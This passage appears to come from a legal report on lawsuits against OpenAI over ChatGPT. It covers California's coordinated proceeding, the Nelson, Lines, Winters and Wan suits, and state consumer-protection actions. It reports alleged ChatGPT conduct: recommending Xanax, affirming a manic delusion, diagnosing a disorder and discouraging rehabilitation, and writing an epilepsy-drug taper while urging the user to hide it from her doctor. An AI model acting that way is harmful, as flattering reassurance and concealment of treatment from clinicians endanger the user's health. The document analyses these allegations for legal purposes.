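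No comparable evidence has been reported in the Nelson case. ChatGPT's memory held a note about Nelson's drug problem, but no report says that an employee read it or reviewed his account. The lack of such evidence matters little to his parents' strict-liability claims, but it matters a good deal to punitive damages, for which the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a much stronger case.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) places Vandana Joshi's suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University among the growing number of product cases against AI companies. In late September 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss Joshi's suit. According to Law360, the company argued in part that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack.

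American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. California made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), after a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a patient's intended victim. A Florida appeals court refused to impose a similar duty on a psychiatrist in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). If Florida law governs Joshi's case, OpenAI's argument is strong, because a judge would have to expect more of a chatbot company than the *Boynton* court expected of a psychiatrist. The same argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's own staff had allegedly identified the danger.

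The argument applies to only a small part of the Nelson case. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court distinguished between creating a danger and failing to protect someone from a danger that others created. Suggesting Xanax is in the first category, so OpenAI can use the argument mainly against the allegation that ChatGPT should have told Nelson to get medical help. No ruling on OpenAI's request in the Florida case has been reported.

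### The order of February 3, 2026

Eight days after filing the November suits, the lawyers asked California's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to put all seven suits and the Raine case before one judge. They called the group the "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco heard the request on January 30, 2026 and granted it four days later. By then, lawyers had given notice of four more cases, making twelve in all.

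San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists them under a broader title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", and the number JCCP 5431:

- **San Francisco:** *Raine*, *Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Irwin* and *First County Bank*
- **Los Angeles:** *Fox* (over Ceccanti's death), *Shamblin*, *Madden*, *Brooks* and *Gray*
- **San Diego:** *DeCruise*
- **Alameda:** *Jacquez*

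The new title fits the Nelson case better, because an accidental overdose is not mainly a psychological injury. OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT is a product, and the new title does not settle that question.

California allows coordination when suits in different courts share a question of fact or law and having one judge hear them all would serve justice better than having several. The judge deciding whether to coordinate considers how much the shared questions dominate the cases, how convenient coordination would be, how far each case has progressed, and the risk of conflicting rulings. Murphy found the cases complex and suitable for coordination but wrote little about how he applied these factors.

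The lawyers gave fuller reasons in their petition. All eight original cases concerned GPT-4o, nearly the same defendants, and injuries in or after April 2025. Without coordination, OpenAI would probably challenge each complaint on the same grounds, including the First Amendment, and different judges might reach different answers. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. (The petition also lists a wrongful-death claim for Hannah Madden, who is alive, presumably by mistake.)

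They relied heavily on *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), which involved about 600 suits over breast implants. The trial judge had refused coordination because the implants had different makers, designs and warnings. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that one judge could organise the shared work and separate any case with unusual problems. The ChatGPT cases have much more in common than the implant cases did, since they all concern one company's chatbot.

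OpenAI and Altman supported the petition. The Raines and First County Bank, both represented by Edelson PC, opposed it. The order does not include their reasons, but one was probably delay. Raine was the oldest case and OpenAI had already answered the complaint, so the Raines had the most to lose by waiting for the others.

Murphy paused the cases until a judge took over the coordinated proceeding. In the meantime, nobody could file discovery motions or continue to challenge a complaint, though lawyers who had already exchanged discovery requests still had to negotiate in good faith over incomplete answers. Murphy cancelled a February 19 hearing on OpenAI's separate request for a pause because his order made it unnecessary. The pause may help explain why the company had filed only one answer in these cases when Nelson's parents sued in May.

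He recommended San Francisco for the proceeding and named the First Appellate District to review its rulings. The choice of appeals court could matter to families well beyond this group. A published decision from a California appeals court binds trial judges throughout the state unless another appeals court disagrees, so the first appeal on whether ChatGPT is a product could settle the question in most of their cases.

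### How a later case joins

A new suit over ChatGPT joins the proceeding only if the judge in charge adds it. Under California's court rules, a party asks the judge to add the suit, the other parties have a short time to object, and the judge weighs the same factors as before. This is usually routine when both sides agree.

Before the January hearing, the lawyers emailed Murphy a spreadsheet that included a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton. He left her suit out because he had no evidence that they had given proper notice of it, but said they could raise it with the next judge.

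Some plaintiffs tell the court when they file that their case is related to the coordinated proceeding. Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on May 6, 2026, six days before Nelson's parents did. According to Tech Observer, he filed his suit as related to JCCP 5431, alleging that ChatGPT harmed him psychologically over several months and that OpenAI failed to respond to four notifications about suicide. Calling a case related alerts the court to the overlap but does not by itself add the case to the coordinated proceeding.

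The proceeding has grown quickly. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, an undated notice probably from the summer of 2026, counts 19 cases. By December 1 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced that family's suit on October 16, so a case can join within about six weeks of being announced.

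A coordinated proceeding in California can include only cases in the state courts. Lyons's suit, the Tumbler Ridge suits and Joshi's suit are in federal court, so they continue separately.

### What coordination changes for a family

Under *McGhan*, coordinated cases do not need a joint trial. For a family, coordination mainly changes who does the pretrial work and the order in which the cases move.

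Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. On August 4, 2026, he approved a leadership team that the plaintiffs' firms had jointly proposed, made up of four co-lead lawyers, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he would change the team if its members failed to cooperate. He had some reason to worry, since the firms had earlier disagreed about coordination.

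Lead lawyers in such a proceeding normally question company witnesses for all the families and argue the motions that affect everyone, while each family's own lawyer concentrates on the facts of its case. Sharing this work saves a great deal of money. Nelson's parents could use testimony about GPT-4o's launch without paying to question every executive themselves, although judges sometimes require families who benefit from shared work to help pay for it out of any money they recover.

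Coordination also means that other plaintiffs' priorities shape the evidence. The suicide cases require records about self-harm and emotional dependence. Nelson's parents also need to know how OpenAI trained GPT-4o to answer questions about drugs, which plaintiffs in the suicide cases have little reason to ask about. The parents do have a connection to the leadership through Rachel Lanier, one of the co-leads, whose firm filed the Shamblin suit with two of the parents' three legal teams.

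A shared ruling carries a similar risk. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT's flattering manner is a product feature but the information in its answers is not, the Raines could build most of their case on the finding about manner. Nelson's parents would have to explain why a recommendation of Xanax is part of the manner rather than the information. They could ask for separate treatment of their licensing claim, which depends on a statute that does not govern the suicide cases.

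Judges often try a few representative cases first, and both sides use the verdicts to estimate what the rest are worth. The Nelson case would be an odd choice because most of the others concern suicide or delusions, so it might have to wait unless similar cases over medical advice join it. The lawyers argued in their petition that mass injury cases almost always settle only after a court has grouped them. In a group settlement, Nelson's parents might receive less than the family of a child, because OpenAI would insist on a deduction for Nelson's own drinking and drug use.

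Lanier also co-led the trial team that won a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube in *KGM v. Meta*. That case came from Judge Kuhl's social media proceeding in Los Angeles. Kuhl had dismissed the product claims, but the plaintiff reached a jury on negligence. The result should encourage families who have pleaded ordinary negligence, although Nelson's parents do not appear to be among them. It also suggests that these cases may move slowly, since more than two years passed between Kuhl's ruling and the verdict.

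### Where the Nelson case stands

Published reports do not say whether the Nelson suit is one of the 33. It probably is or soon will be. The parents sued in San Francisco over the same model and almost the same defendants as the earlier cases, and two of their legal teams had asked the Judicial Council to include suitable future suits. OpenAI also supported coordination, so it would have little reason to object.

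A judge could coordinate the questions about GPT-4o that the cases share and leave the medical ones for later. The best argument for keeping the case separate is that Nelson died after bad drug advice, while the original petition concerned psychological harm, but the court in *McGhan* accepted far larger differences.

As of early December 2026, published reports included no demurrer ruling, no disputed discovery order and no trial date in the coordinated cases, and no ruling on the Nelson claims. Routine orders often go unreported, so Schulman may have decided more than is publicly known. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still open on December 1, according to the Focal. Murphy's stay was due to end once the proceeding had its own trial judge, so his order is no longer the reason for the wait.

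## Suits filed since May 2026

On July 1, 2026, seven weeks after Nelson's parents sued, two of their legal teams filed nearly the same claims for Michael Lines, whose case had little to do with medical advice. Later plaintiffs have applied the licensing theory to health questions more directly, and one of those suits has facts that support the theory better than Nelson's do. State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, which generally don't require anyone to have been injured.

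### Michael Lines and Scott Winters

Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, alleges that during a manic episode in early 2025, ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. According to *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, he wrote that he worried he was "just in a crazy delusion", and ChatGPT replied that doubt was part of the journey. He later overdosed on several medications while talking to it. Paramedics found him unconscious, and he survived. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that he blames a lack of safeguards.

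He brings seven claims, all of the Nelson family's except wrongful death and the survival action. Because he is alive, he can seek damages for his own suffering, while Nelson's family almost certainly cannot seek damages for Nelson's.

The licensing claim fits Lines's case poorly. Section 2052, California's ban on unlicensed medical practice, covers mental conditions, so his lawyers could call ChatGPT's reassurance a false diagnosis of good health. But a priest could have told him the same thing without a medical licence. His claims about sycophancy and the lack of any response to an obvious psychiatric emergency are stronger.

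Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI on July 22, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He had been asking ChatGPT about bowel and prostate problems since 2024, and he uploaded X-rays and lab results. In June 2025, a dizzy spell forced him to stop mid-sermon. Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* alleges that ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and praised him for recovering at home in a recliner.

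On July 13, doctors found massive blood clots in both his lungs and concluded that his lack of movement had probably caused them. They also doubted that he had dysautonomia. The complaint says that the day after his emergency, ChatGPT was encouraging him to avoid the rehabilitation programme the doctors had recommended.

Winters has a clearer medical claim than Lines because he was trying to treat an illness, and ChatGPT allegedly named a condition, planned his recovery and advised him on combining prescription drugs. Tech Justice Law also alleges, in *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, that the chatbot used his religious faith to keep him away from hospital.

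Causation is harder for him to prove than that account suggests. His doctors thought that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If so, he was ill before ChatGPT told him to stay in the recliner, and his best argument is that its advice delayed his treatment. OpenAI will also point out that emergency workers examined him after the sermon and told him his condition appeared stable.

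Nelson's parents say ChatGPT became less cautious when GPT-4o replaced the older model. But Winters used GPT-4o from the start, and in October 2024 it told him when to see a doctor. His lawyers use a graph to argue that such reminders became rarer as he relied on it more. The launch of GPT-4o cannot explain a change that happened months later in the same model. Updates or long use might explain it. Either explanation would help the design claims but weaken the claim against Altman over the rushed launch.

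One possible explanation is an April 2025 update that let ChatGPT draw on past conversations as well as saved notes. Paying users got it first, so whether it affected Nelson's last chats may depend on whether he had a subscription.

Winters brings the same seven claims as Lines and adds one for invasion of privacy under the California constitution. The California Supreme Court held in *Hill v. NCAA* (1994) that the state's constitutional right to privacy applies to private organisations as well as the government. A plaintiff must show a protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion. Winters says ChatGPT invaded his mind by manipulating his decisions about his health.

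Winters's lawyers support this ambitious theory with a 1986 decision about lie-detector tests, in which the California Supreme Court called the mind a "quintessential zone of human privacy". But a lie detector tries to extract thoughts that a person wants to keep private, whereas Winters volunteered his and objects to the reply. If harmful persuasion were enough for liability, advertisers and preachers could face the same claim, so a judge would need a way to separate manipulation from ordinary bad advice.

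Parts of the complaint also appear to be copied from cases about people who died. It relies on California's survival statute and asks for damages "recoverable as successors-in-interest", although Winters is alive. His lawyers can easily correct this, because an injured person does not need that statute to sue.

According to ArentFox Schiff, his suit is now in the coordinated San Francisco proceeding. That should help Nelson's parents, whose case would otherwise fit poorly among suits over suicide and delusions. Both sets of plaintiffs need OpenAI's records on how it trained and tested ChatGPT's health answers.

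In another suit reported in the autumn, a man says ChatGPT's advice on treating his mental health problems led to a crisis. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that the suit alleges a violation of California law. His claim is closer to the Nelson theory than Lines's is, because advice about treatment is easier to call medical practice than encouragement of a religious delusion.

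### The epilepsy patient who stopped her medication

On October 27, 2026, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu sued over the death of their only child, Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old machine-learning engineer at Amazon in Seattle. She had had epilepsy since she was 14, and the drug lamotrigine had reduced her seizures to a few a month. According to *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026), she learned in November 2025 that Amazon was laying her off, and before job interviews she worried that the drug was affecting her speech.

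In January, ChatGPT drew up schedules for reducing her full daily dose to zero within a few weeks. Her parents allege that it advised her not to mention the plan at a doctor's appointment and praised her for declining a blood test that would have revealed it. Within days of starting the taper, she reported confusion, gaps in time and episodes like her old seizures, and ChatGPT told her that her brain was adjusting.

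Her last message, on February 11, was about pain in her head. ChatGPT said the pain was not dangerous. She was found dead three days later. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, in which a person with epilepsy dies without another evident cause.

New York Times reporters read more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and counted at least 158 occasions when she expressed worry. *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), the Straits Times reprint of their article, says she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. As with the Nelson logs, journalists checked the conversations themselves, so the public account does not rest only on passages the lawyers chose.

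Her parents sued OpenAI, three related companies and Altman. Their claims include product liability, failure to warn, wrongful death and negligence through the unlicensed practice of medicine and psychology. Including psychology in the negligence claim could let them recover damages for its unlicensed practice. Winters's lawyers used the psychology rules only in his unfair-competition claim.

The suit also shows the theory spreading to other lawyers. Schenk Law Firm, which does not represent the Nelson family, represents Wan's parents. The day after they sued, Colliander reported that their case was already part of the coordinated proceeding. A formal order that soon would be unusual, so the lawyers may only have filed it as a related case.

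Wan's parents argue that the Model Spec treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule, but treats the limit on medical advice as a default that users can talk ChatGPT out of. Their argument is more persuasive than the Nelson family's reliance on "inform - not influence", because it concerns medical advice directly. OpenAI can answer that medicine needs more flexible rules than copyright. A doctor checking a dose and a patient hiding that they are tapering off a drug may ask the same question, and a firm rule against answering would also deny the doctor an answer.

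### Which suit has the best facts for the licensing claim

| User | Health problem | What ChatGPT allegedly did | When | User's home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson | Nausea after taking kratom | Suggested Xanax and gave a dose range | May 2025 | California |
| Lines | Manic episode | Reassured him about a delusion | March 2025 | California |
| Winters | Dizzy spells | Diagnosed a disorder and planned his recovery | June and July 2025 | Florida |
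| Wan | Epilepsy | Wrote schedules for stopping a prescribed drug | January and February 2026 | Washington state |

Wan's parents have the strongest facts. She had a diagnosed illness and an effective prescription, and ChatGPT allegedly replaced her doctors' treatment with its own. Their lawyer, Benjamin Schenk, says it also adjusted the taper schedule when she had seizures. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* identifies the taper as the basis of the claim that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine. A judge could accept that claim without deciding whether every symptom checker needs a licence.

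California's exemption for alternative practitioners supports this view, because it excludes those who recommend stopping a drug that a licensed practitioner prescribed. The legislature therefore considered such advice too dangerous to allow even from practitioners it otherwise exempted. Nothing reported from Nelson's chats fits that restriction as closely.

Wan's parents can also cite her own specialist, Nicholas Poolos, to show that the advice was bad. He told the New York Times that it would have been malpractice for him to take away a drug that was clearly working. Nelson's parents have a toxicologist's criticism of ChatGPT's answer, but no treating doctor whose plan it overrode.

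Wan began her taper after California's two new AI provisions, sections 4999.9 and 1714.46, had taken effect, so her parents would also avoid the timing objection that probably defeats Nelson's and Winters's damages claims under section 4999.9. They would still need evidence that ChatGPT implied a licensed human was advising her, and Colliander reports no such statement.

Her home in Seattle is a weakness in the section 2052 claim because part of the statute refers to treating the sick "in this state", although the part about diagnosing and prescribing has no such limit. OpenAI can argue that California's licensing law protects only patients in California. Her parents can respond that it also governs a San Francisco company wherever its customers live.

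If Washington law applied instead, breaking a safety statute would usually count only as evidence of negligence. Washington also generally forbids punitive damages, but it would let her estate seek damages for her suffering, which California's current law does not allow. Winters could lose more if Florida law governed his case, because Florida bars most negligence plaintiffs from recovering anything if they are more than half at fault.

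Wan's repeated questions gave ChatGPT many chances to stop the taper, and its reassurances make it easier to argue that a warning would have worked. The lamotrigine level in her blood was about a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. But people with epilepsy can die suddenly even while taking their medication, and she was still having seizures before the taper. To prove causation, her parents need an expert to explain how much the low drug level increased her risk of sudden death.

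OpenAI will probably blame Wan for hiding the plan from her doctors, and may add that, as a machine-learning engineer, she should have known that chatbots make mistakes. Her parents can respond to the first point that ChatGPT allegedly advised her to keep quiet. As in the Nelson case, OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said that it involved an older version of ChatGPT. The company retired GPT-4o the day after she died.

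### Other private suits

Tech Justice Law has continued to file suits over matters other than medical advice. Its 2026 *Carrier* complaint concerns another death. On October 14, it and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco, on behalf of James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and Mathias Habib. The Habib suit appears to be the Lebanese family's suit over a teenager's suicide.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's state courts, and that the group expected the four new ones to join the proceeding. A mother and her two children filed a separate proposed class action in federal court on October 13, accusing OpenAI of improperly acquiring children's data.

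### Florida and the eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. The state's Attorney General brought claims under Florida's consumer-protection law and common law, stating that the action serves the public interest. The state pleads OpenAI's public statements from its own knowledge and most other matters "upon information and belief". This suits a deception claim because the state can read OpenAI's advertising without waiting for internal documents.

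On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, one in each state. The states shared lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. With Florida's case, nine state courts may consider many of the same allegations separately from the San Francisco proceeding.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of saying its products were safe when they were not, emphasising its assurances to parents and the risks to children. They also challenge its description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable" and accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite its age ratings and an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research as evidence that it created a false appearance of safety. Some claims go well beyond chatbots, such as Iowa's separate count over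 OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

These suits require different proof from the Nelson family's case:

| | Nelson's family | A state attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have been harmed | Nelson and his relatives | Usually no particular person |
| What the plaintiff must prove | OpenAI's wrongdoing contributed to his death | OpenAI's statements or practices were deceptive or unfair |
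| What the plaintiff can win | Damages and, under the Unfair Competition Law, court orders | Court orders, civil penalties and sometimes refunds |
| Who receives the money | The family | Mostly the state, with any refunds going to consumers |

Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act applies whether or not a deceptive statement misled or damaged anyone, so Arizona could win without proving why any particular user trusted ChatGPT. The Nelson family's fraud theory is much harder to prove because it requires showing that Nelson relied on the deception.

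The penalties can also be large even without any individual loss. Arizona allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation, so if a court counted 10,000 violations, the maximum would be $100 million. There is often a major dispute over how to count violations, because one advertisement may reach millions of people.

Florida's consumer-protection law expressly excludes claims for personal injury or death, so a Florida family could not use it to recover damages for a child's overdose. A state victory might force OpenAI to change its advertising or its product, but it would not compensate Nelson's family. California's attorney general could bring a similar case under the Unfair Competition Law without proving that anyone lost money, which Nelson's parents must prove to get the court orders they seek.

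The states also avoid some of OpenAI's best defences. They can challenge what the company said about ChatGPT without establishing that it is a product, and the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertising. OpenAI can argue that words such as "trustworthy" are general praise that no reasonable customer treats as a guarantee. That argument would be weaker against a specific promise about testing or protections for children. Florida can also pursue Altman if he took a direct part in the deception, and would not have to show that he personally took over OpenAI's safety duties.

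Dangerous medical advice is a limited part of the eight October suits. The states cite it alongside violence, suicide, delusions and poor tax advice as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were false. The states do not need to prove that ChatGPT practised medicine, so a win for them would not decide the Nelson family's licensing claim. Their investigations could still help the parents if investigators uncover records of what OpenAI knew about its models' medical mistakes.
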